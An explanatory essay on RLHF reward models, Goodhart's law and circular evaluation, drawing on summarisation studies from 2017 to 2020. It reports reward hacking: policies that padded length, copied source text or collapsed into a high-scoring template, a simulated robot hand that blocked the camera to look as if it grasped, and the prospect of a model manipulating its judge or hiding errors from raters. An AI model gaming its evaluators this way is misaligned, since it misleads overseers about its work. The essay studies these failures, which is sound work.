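# Circular evaluation and Goodhart's law in training AI on human preferences

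## Reward models, proxies and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for success, such as summarising a text or answering an open question. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, fit a statistical model to the choices, and train the AI system to score well under that model. Because these tasks have no written rule for success, developers usually check whether the system has improved by asking people again.

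In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used human preferences to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They paid people to read a post and pick the better of two summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained the summariser to score well on the reward model. To evaluate the summariser, they had people compare its summaries with those the posters had written, and people preferred the summariser's more often than not.

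The votes could mean that the summariser had learned to write better summaries, or that it had learned what this kind of person, with these instructions and this much time, tends to pick. Suppose such people prefer summaries that are a little long or sound confident. The fitted model will learn that preference, training will push the summariser towards it, and the final vote will reward it again. Only part of the win is then real improvement, and we can't tell from the vote how much.

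"Raters" here means the people who judge outputs, also called labelers, annotators or evaluators. "Quality" means how well an output serves its purpose, whether or not raters can tell.

### From choices to a score

Researchers call the fitted model a reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Raters never supply that number. They only pick A or B, so the training procedure has to infer a scale from a pile of choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the usual rule in two steps. Give every output a positive strength p, and let the chance that a rater prefers A to B be A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength leaves

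P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, two outputs with equal scores split the raters evenly. If A's score is higher by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of choices for A. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so each further point raises A's share by less than the one before.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so developers can put zero anywhere. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data. A high score is therefore a prediction that raters would choose an output over lower-scoring ones, and a reward model could make such predictions perfectly even if all the outputs were bad.

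Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model's parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded choices. For each pair, this term is about 0.31 if the model scores the rater's choice 1 point above the rejected output, and about 1.31 if it scores the choice 1 point below. The only fact about the world that enters this calculation is which output the rater picked, so a hasty or mistaken pick counts the same as a wise one.

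### Training against the score

The model that writes the outputs is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In training, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n outputs for the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Selecting for high scores still exerts the same sort of pressure.

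Developers commonly restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from each output's score, where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to summary y of post x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the penalty's weight. If a summary has become ten times as probable, the penalty is 2.3β. The logarithm's average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far those outputs have moved from the starting model's. Best-of-n also moves outputs away from the starting model's, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

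Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for their KL penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing into one way of writing, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that developers trust the learned score only near the examples that raters compared. KL divergence is also a rough measure of that closeness. As Gao and colleagues point out, a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and other changes can increase KL without affecting any score.

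RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference training mostly shapes style and other subtle properties that are hard to quantify. Developers have no answer key for these properties, and the easiest way to test them is to collect another round of ratings.

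### Goodhart's law

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the thing they want. The standard warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 discussion of audit in British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart.

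The two wordings differ slightly. Strathern's is about the measure alone, while Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which held when people only observed it but broke down when they tried to use it for control. Neither explains why the relationship breaks down, which matters to anyone who wants to prevent it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so keeps only the states of the world where the proxy exceeds a threshold. Best-of-n sampling is nearly the same procedure.

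In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The highest-scoring of fifty summaries is probably good, but the reward model probably overrates it.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may have been better at every length that raters compared, but if a policy raises its score by writing answers ten times that long, those comparisons are no longer evidence that the answers are better. Gao and colleagues mention seeing policies that wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

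In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds length without adding information.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. A model that can work out what its raters check could leave its errors where they don't look. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating the judge among the standard forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

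Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, as the examples above show. Any of them can cause excessive length, so we cannot tell from the symptom alone which variant caused it.

The regressional case is simple enough to work through. Suppose that proxy = quality + noise, where quality and noise are independent, both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and both have the same variance. An output scores 3. What quality should one expect? The 3 is a sum of two parts that have identical distributions, so neither part has a better claim to it than the other, and each has an expected value of 1.5. The expected quality is 1.5, half of what the score suggests. In general, with averages set to zero,

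expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

A score of 3 implies an expected quality of 2.4 if the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of quality, and 0.6 if it is four times as large.

The proxy in this example is unbiased. Its errors average to zero over all outputs, so a developer who tested it on a random sample would find nothing wrong. The overstatement appears only among outputs selected for their high scores. If both variances are 1, roughly one output in sixty scores 3 or more, so even a modest best-of-n search will routinely find such outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects and say that it affects every inexact measure.

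Regressional Goodhart is also the mildest variant. When the proxy score rises from 3 to 4, expected quality still rises, though only from 1.5 to 2. Gao and colleagues inferred that if all the error were of this kind, true performance would never fall as the proxy rose. It did fall in their experiments, so they suspected another cause, mainly the extremal variant. Non-normal noise can also cause a fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that errors with heavy enough tails can make further optimisation harmful.

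*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares the regressional case to drafting basketball players by height alone. It treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning shows how far to discount the proxy. Discounting does correct the forecast. A developer who halves every score will expect 1.5 from the winning output instead of expecting 3 and getting 1.5. But halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the developer still needs a better proxy to choose a better output.

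### Two gaps between a score and quality

So far "the thing wanted" has stood for a single target. In training on human preferences there are two candidates for it, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. A reward model approximates what raters would say. What raters say is itself an approximation to quality. If all three sit on a common scale, then

score − quality = (score − rater judgement) + (rater judgement − quality).

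The first bracket is reward-model error, the difference between the learned score and what raters think. The second is rater error, the difference between what raters think and what is good. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which combines the two errors. Combining them may be harmless in a general theory of reward hacking, but it is a problem when deciding what an experiment has shown.

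A reward model might give two summaries a score of 3 when the true quality of each is 1. If human raters would give the first summary a 1, new ratings would quickly reveal the model's error. But if raters would give the second a 3, because it reads well and its mistake is hard to spot, new ratings would confirm the wrong score. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't fix this, because averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between raters. Agreement among the raters wouldn't show that the score is correct either. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), which presents a rating procedure designed specifically for high agreement, cautions that agreement need not coincide with correctness.

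Gao and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly. They study the mismatch between the reward model and the labels it learned from, and they say the main limitation of their set-up is that it cannot capture a further mismatch, between those labels and what people actually intend. Stiennon and colleagues ran into reward-model error and guarded against rater error. They wrote that their reward model "isn't a perfect representation of our labeler preferences". When an edit meant to improve a summary also shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model they tested this way preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The 14-point difference is reward-model error, which we can see because humans judged the same edits. The comparison doesn't show why the humans passed over the other 23.6% of the edits. Those edits may have improved nothing,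 or the raters may also have favored longer summaries.

The same team also tried to reduce rater error. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the project's researchers thought were fairly poor, so the team instructed its own labelers closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. This helps to the extent that researchers notice what labelers miss, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both groups make.

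*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a clear example of rater error. People judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images while it learned to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object so that it appeared to grasp it. A reward model that predicted those viewers' judgments perfectly would have given this behavior a high score. More viewers watching the same images would have made the same mistake, but a second camera angle would have shown that the hand was not holding the object.

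For text, the check on raters' judgements is usually a more careful reader. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer in a timid or an authoritative manner. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and did so by more when the answer sounded assertive. Compared with ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the timid answers, while the researchers reported fewer. The researchers do not present their own marks as an unbiased standard, and they compared only a subset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The design can detect rater error because it adds a more careful judgement than the raters' own, which another batch of crowdworkers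 could not have provided.

Raters can be wrong about a summary's quality if that quality is defined by something other than their opinion. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to a reader who sees only the summary. This depends on what such a reader comes away believing, which one could test by giving people the summary alone and asking them what the post said. A rater who has the post on the same screen is predicting the result of that test, and can predict wrongly. Rater error is harder to define for an output that exists only to amuse, because a rater's amusement is close to the quality being judged.

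More comparisons and a larger reward model reduce reward-model error but not rater error, because a reward model that imitates its raters more exactly also imitates their mistakes more exactly. To reduce rater error, developers have to change how the judging is done, by giving raters more time, more information or narrower questions, or by adding a check on the facts.

### Two meanings of "circular"

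"Circular evaluation" here means grading a system by the same raters, or the same kind of judgement, that it was trained to satisfy. The practice has no established name. Hosking and colleagues describe it, observing that human preference has become the usual standard for evaluating language models and, increasingly, the objective for training them. Liu and colleagues argue that summarisation models tuned on human feedback may overfit human evaluation when raters are free to follow general preferences that have little to do with the article being summarised.

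Evaluations can be more or less circular. Hiring new raters barely reduces the circularity if they get the same instructions and the same few minutes. Replacing people with an AI judge may not reduce it either, if the judge learned from similar preferences, and having a model grade its own output is completely circular. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports an evaluation that partly guards against this. Five language models scored one another's summaries and the human-written references, and the researchers discarded each model's scores for its own summaries. They also asked separately about informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Human raters and AI judges both found the models' summaries polished but less informative than the references. If asked only which summary was better, they could have let the polish make up for the missing content.

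A circular evaluation is still useful because it measures reward-model error directly. Stiennon and colleagues used one to discover that optimising too hard against their reward model produced summaries that raters liked less. But a favourable result is evidence of quality only if there is some independent reason to trust the raters on that task.

Cyclic preferences are a separate problem from circular evaluation, despite the similar name. Preferences are cyclic when raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). A Bradley–Terry reward model must therefore get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, however much data it has. This is a form of reward-model error, and asking raters to compare all three pairs will reveal it. Circular evaluation can occur even when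 every rater's preferences are consistent, and in that case asking the same raters to compare more pairs does not help.

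## Summaries that copied their source, 2019

ROUGE scores a summary by counting the words or word sequences it shares with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same text. It is easy to compute and became the standard measure in automatic summarisation. Before they had reward models, some researchers also began to train summarisation models against it.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model in the usual way on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. They added the second stage because the usual method teaches a model to predict one reference summary word by word, although an article has many valid summaries, and ROUGE is more tolerant of different wording. The model's score on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words whether or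 not they form sentences, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. But when people rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary of a report on a motor race ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the summary from the conventionally trained model.

A third model, trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives, got the best readability rating, 7.04, with a ROUGE-1 score of 39.87. Including ROUGE in the training objective was therefore useful, although training on ROUGE alone was harmful. The human ratings could show this because they were not used in training.

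People's ratings can expose the faults of ROUGE, so an obvious next step is to train on the ratings. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did this with existing ratings of five summaries of each of 500 news articles, 2,500 summaries in all. ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly well when averaged over many articles. But reinforcement learning requires comparing summaries of the same article, and there the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was only 0.29. Böhm and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference summary. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings on summaries held back from its training.

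Böhm and colleagues then replaced ROUGE with the learned reward in an existing summariser that selects sentences and rephrases them. On a scale from 1 to 3, its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, while its ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2. A second system, which only selected sentences, scored 2.52 against 2.27 for its closest rival, but it had also been given a fixed bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, so the result can't be attributed to the learned reward alone. Both tests were small, with three people rating summaries of 20 articles in the first and five people rating summaries of 30 articles in the second. Because human judgements were now used both to train the reward and to evaluate the summaries, higher ratings were weaker evidence of quality than they had been in 2017.

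### Sixty thousand choices

In the same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tried the idea with far more human data in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, in a positive, happy way for one and in a vividly descriptive way for the other. The other two tasks were summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles and summarising Reddit posts. The reference summaries for the Reddit posts were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines that the posters had added.

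Raters working through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The reward model therefore used a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the probability of choosing output b is e^r(b) divided by the sum of e^r over all four outputs. Showing four outputs at once lets raters compare more options for each long article they read.

The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices from raters. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. They can hardly be wrong about whether a passage sounds happy, just as they can hardly be wrong about whether a passage amuses them.

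For summarisation, the team collected 60,000 choices for each main model "online", meaning while the policy was still training. They kept sending new summaries to the raters and retrained the reward model 19 times to keep its scores reliable as the policy's outputs changed. They requested choices fastest at the start and had three quarters of the additional ones by the halfway point. The online version won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news against a model trained on 60,000 choices collected in advance.

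The final evaluation used 1,024 texts from each source, with three raters per text, a majority vote, and the same instructions as in training. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called this result "worrisome" and examined the model's summaries.

It was copying. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same experiments, gives the share of sentences that do not appear in the source. The researchers also counted how many of 30 summaries from each model made only statements that the source supported:

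| Summaries from | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 96.7% | 98.9% | not counted | not counted |
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on references | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on raters' choices | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

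The copying was somewhat selective. The model's summary began with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". For news articles, the figure fell from 77.6% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label like "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but cautioned that the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the raters' choices may have taught the model only to copy.

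### Why raters chose the copies

The written instructions told raters that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. They didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues' first explanation is that raters who followed these instructions would pick copies, because the sentences GPT-2 happened to copy were usually true, while most of its original summaries contained false statements. Training would then make copying more common.

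This explains why copies beat bad paraphrases, but not why they beat the references, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message, according to OpenAI's post. Their second explanation is that raters were saving time. To check a paraphrase, a rater has to read the article and think about what it means, whereas a copied sentence only has to be found. A rater in a hurry could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

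The time-saving explanation is an inference from the raters' choices; the researchers report no timings or interviews. But a comparison with the "lead-3" baseline, which just copies the first three sentences of a text, supports it. Raters preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They even preferred it to the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. News articles often open with their main points, but Reddit posts often don't, so the 97% is harder to explain by the quality of the summaries.

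Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same output out of four, where random choice would give 25%. On Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. If raters had been applying the researchers' standard carelessly, they should have agreed with researchers at least as often as with one another. They did on the happiness task, where they agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38%. The reversal on summaries suggests, tentatively, that raters shared a standard of their own, but the researcher-rater figure for summaries has a margin of error of 5 points. The outputs also came from the original GPT-2, which copied much less than the trained model, so these figures don't directly measure disagreement about copying.

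### Where the error lay

Reward-model error can't account for much of this. The reward model gave copies higher scores, and raters also favoured fresh copies when the researchers showed them some. The lead-3 result is stronger evidence, because those summaries were produced without a reward model and raters still chose them over the references. The reward model had learned a preference that raters really held. If that preference was mistaken, the error was the raters', and their instructions were partly responsible.

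The reward model probably still had errors, or training had partly failed, because a policy that had perfectly learned what raters liked would not have lost to lead-3. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices also lost to one trained on 30,000, by 60% to 40%, which the researchers attributed to noise. But fixing any such errors would have moved the policy closer to the raters' preference for copied text.

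Picking the copied summary may well have been a sensible shortcut for raters at first. Perhaps one in four summaries by the original GPT-2 was accurate, so the copied one was likely to be the best. Once the policy copied nearly everything, copying no longer separated good summaries from bad ones, and a rater who relied on it would have paid little attention to whether the copied sentences were the important ones. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, except that the proxy that stopped working was the raters' own shortcut.

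The quality checks were poorly suited to catching raters who favoured copied summaries. Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions to which several trusted raters had given the same answer, and removed those who did badly. If the trusted raters also favoured copies, this test would have kept freelancers who did the same. Online collection made quality control harder, because choices came back within about half an hour and a poor rater's choices could enter the training data before anyone noticed. For its next summarisation project, the team collected choices in large batches instead.

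Ziegler and colleagues saw the danger of circular evaluation, and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. Automatic scoring would not have solved the problem. ROUGE ranked the copying model below the one trained on references, but on news it gave lead-3 a higher average than either. The problem came to light because the researchers read the summaries and disagreed with the raters. They had routinely judged outputs themselves during the project, but felt uneasy about publishing those judgements and reported only the accuracy counts. They therefore gave no figure for their opinion that the references were better.

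They also suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best of several flawed ones. Choosing forces a rater to weigh a missing point against a false one, and honest people weigh these differently. Describing or correcting the problems avoids that trade-off, and would also make it harder for raters to rely on spotting copied text.

### Whether copying is a fault

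Selecting sentences from the source is a long-established method called extractive summarisation, and the raters may have been right to like it. The best evidence comes from a study a year later by Stiennon and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers. Their raters, who were more closely supervised, also preferred lead-3 (the article's first three sentences) to the news references, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of the gap came from lead-3 being 50% longer, but the researchers estimated that it would still score 5.68 at equal length. This time they examined the raters' explanations and found them reasonable. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the raters had favoured lead-3 by 3 points or more. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers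 who had already seen the headline.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) confirmed that these references are weak, since raters scored them below the output of most automatic systems. They then paid freelance writers for better summaries. Raters judged the best language model's summaries to be about as good as the writers', although the model copied far more. Some raters consistently preferred the model's summaries, and others the writers'. Liking copied text is therefore partly a matter of taste, and the result of a majority vote depends on which raters are hired.

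The Reddit reference summaries had problems too. Ziegler and colleagues printed one for a long post about a musician that reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater who preferred three copied sentences to that wasn't making a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues later filtered the Reddit data for quality and found that simple extraction did poorly with their raters. This suggests the 2019 judging was faulty, but they had changed both the raters and the references, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

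The objection therefore weakens the evidence from the references, especially for news, but checking whether a summary is copied is still not a good way to judge it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries made entirely of extracts from news articles, and 30.3% had at least one misleading feature. In one article, the sentences "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it" explained why an Indian army team planned to climb Mount Everest and clean up. A summary dropped them, so "That's why" followed a sentence about most climbers failing to reach the top, and the summary gave the wrong reason for the climb even though every word was copied. Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and lead-3 had the fewest of the 16 systems tested.

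Looking for copied text can also be unfair to human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* notes that people often add true background that the source lacks, which counts as an error if the summary is checked only against the source. On one set of science articles, human references scored below the average of five recent models under this check, but their scores recovered when the researchers verified claims against outside sources. In 2019, raters were instructed to treat any information in a summary that was missing from the source text as a defect.

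The accuracy of the copies also doesn't show that the model had learned to avoid false statements. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) point out in *Faithful or Extractive?* that any summariser can become more accurate by copying more, and they propose comparing systems at equal levels of copying. The 2019 figures allow a rough version of this comparison. The model trained on references and then on raters' choices still wrote mostly new sentences, and it was accurate on 20 of 30 news articles and 11 of 30 Reddit posts. Training on references alone had given 19 and 8, so the raters' 60,000 choices had made the model little more truthful when it used its own words.

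## Reddit summaries trained and graded by the same people, 2020

The researchers were disappointed with the copying models of 2019, even though the raters had liked them. For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues kept the general method but tried to bring the raters' judgement closer to their own. They collected the raters' choices in large batches, which gave them time to check the work. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had less reason to hurry.

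New raters began with paid practice on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's later questions came from a common pool so the team could measure agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room and discussed disagreements on video calls. They kept good raters for the whole project and fired the weakest.

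Before choosing between two summaries, a rater read them without the post and wrote down what each seemed to say. The rater then read the post and marked a nine-point scale from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The notes come close to a direct test of quality, since they record what a summary conveys on its own. In one example from the data released by Stiennon and colleagues, a rater's whole note on the poster's own summary is "Unclear what happened." But the notes only informed the choice, which the rater made after reading the post.

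The instructions listed six criteria, generally in order of importance: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Concision's low ranking matters for what the models learned about length.

### Training in rounds

The researchers filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. More than half came from a single forum about relationships. The researchers set aside about 5% of the posts for testing.

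The team first trained language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries. These "supervised" models were the starting point for reinforcement learning and baselines in the final evaluation. Over several rounds, the team then collected comparisons, fitted a reward model and trained a policy, using summaries from new policies in the next batch of comparisons. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the fourth and last on nearly all 64,832.

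The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05. The final 6.7B policy ended at a KL divergence of 14 from its starting model, so the penalty reduced its reward by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points on average. Moving that far therefore increased the total reward only if the reward model's average score rose by more than 0.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people are expected to choose a summary that scores 0.7 points higher than another about 67% of the time.

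Raters then compared each model's summaries of the held-out posts with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger and about 70% for the 6.7B feedback model. When raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the 6.7B feedback model a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for the 6.7B supervised model. The feedback models' biggest advantage was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included.

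The larger model did not share the 2019 models' fault of copying. By a measure based on matching two-word sequences, 46.0% of its text overlapped with the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 48.9%.

### The preference for length

Some of the advantage came from length. OpenAI reported that the raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models "converged to the longest allowable length". To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted an equation to the raters' choices:

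log-odds that A beats B = a(A's model) − a(B's model) + b × log(length of A / length of B).

Each model gets a constant a, and b measures the effect of length. If the two summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, and the preference depends only on the constants. For the 6.7B feedback model, controlling for length lowered the preference over the references from about 70% to 65%, so length accounted for about 5 of the 20 points above 50%.

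Preferring longer summaries isn't necessarily a mistake, since a few more words can hold an important fact under a 48-token limit, and the instructions put concision near the bottom of the list. But the reward model favoured length more than the raters did. When an edit improved a summary and shortened it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time (an appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%). When the improved version was longer, the rates were similar, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people.

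Another test exposed a cruder reward-model error. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end of each, although the posters weren't asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, probably because so many of its training posts did ask for advice. The larger 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time.

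### Pushing the score too far

To find out how far they could usefully optimise against a learned reward, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the third of their four reward models, each with a different KL penalty. Raters compared the summaries from each policy with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as the penalty weakened, the raters' preference for them fell further below what the reward model predicted. Among heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

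The appendix prints samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of about 250. In one post, an athletic 28-year-old man wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then mentions harm to his fitness "both personally and academically", and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". The summary of a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge was nearly the same, with the misspelt "postponees" and the plea at the end. The policy had learned a template that the reward model scored highly for almost any post. The researchers noted that the summaries still kept the rough gist of each post.

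This reward model's training data included no human comparisons of summaries like these. The most heavily optimised summaries in the data had a KL divergence of only about 3. OpenAI found that the best policies' summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of references, so further optimisation soon took a policy beyond the range of nearly everything people had written. This fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Before training the last reward model, the team had raters compare summaries from policies at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The two final policies, at 14 and 18, stayed within that range. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty for reaching 250 would have been 12.5 points of reward.

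Later work with a simulated rater fitted formulas to this rise and fall. The 2020 experiment used real raters, whose votes revealed the failure at once because the summaries were obviously bad. A better policy's summary of the gymnastics post has a less obvious fault. It presents the man's question as whether it is too late for him "given I live in San Jose CA", although he had mentioned the city only in passing. The summary reads smoothly and covers one more fact, so a rater who was checking for coverage could easily miss that the post doesn't make this connection.

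Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test on ROUGE, the word-overlap score. They used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries per post, choosing by ROUGE in one case and by a reward model in the others. With ROUGE, the raters' approval peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. One reason to expect a low ceiling is that the surest way to get a perfect ROUGE score is to copy the poster's summary word for word, which can only tie with the original.

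ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same model and measured how often a rater's choice matched another rater's, the 6.7B reward model's and ROUGE's. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Both summaries from | Another rater | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
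| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B feedback model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

Part of the decline in the last row probably reflects harder choices, because the raters also agreed less with one another. Their figure there has a margin of error of 6 points. The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did, while ROUGE's agreement with raters fell to chance level.

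### Who did the grading

All these experiments treat the raters' vote as the correct answer. In a LessWrong discussion of *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), the commenter nostalgebraist objected that, as far as one could tell, the people who did the final grading were the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. To nostalgebraist, this looked like a variant of "evaluating on training data", a basic error in machine learning. In a longer post, *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist summarized the finding as "if you train on what they like, they like the result more", and added that something would have had to go very wrong for this to be false.

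Stiennon and colleagues don't say explicitly who did the final grading, but there is good indirect evidence that the graders overlapped with the raters whose comparisons were used for training. The researchers kept good raters throughout the project. They also repeated one type of comparison from batch to batch to check whether raters' standards were drifting, which makes most sense if many of the raters stayed the same.

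The released data label each choice with an anonymous rater ID, which later researchers have used to model individual tastes. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) selected the five raters with the most training comparisons and drew 1,238 validation comparisons from each. These may not be the comparisons behind the headline results, because the validation data also include choices that the 2020 team used to select models. Still, nostalgebraist was probably right that the same people supplied the training comparisons and graded the results.

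In the reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, none of the four reviewers asks whether the graders had also supplied the choices used for training. One praises the comparison of agreement rates as useful for judging the quality of the labels.

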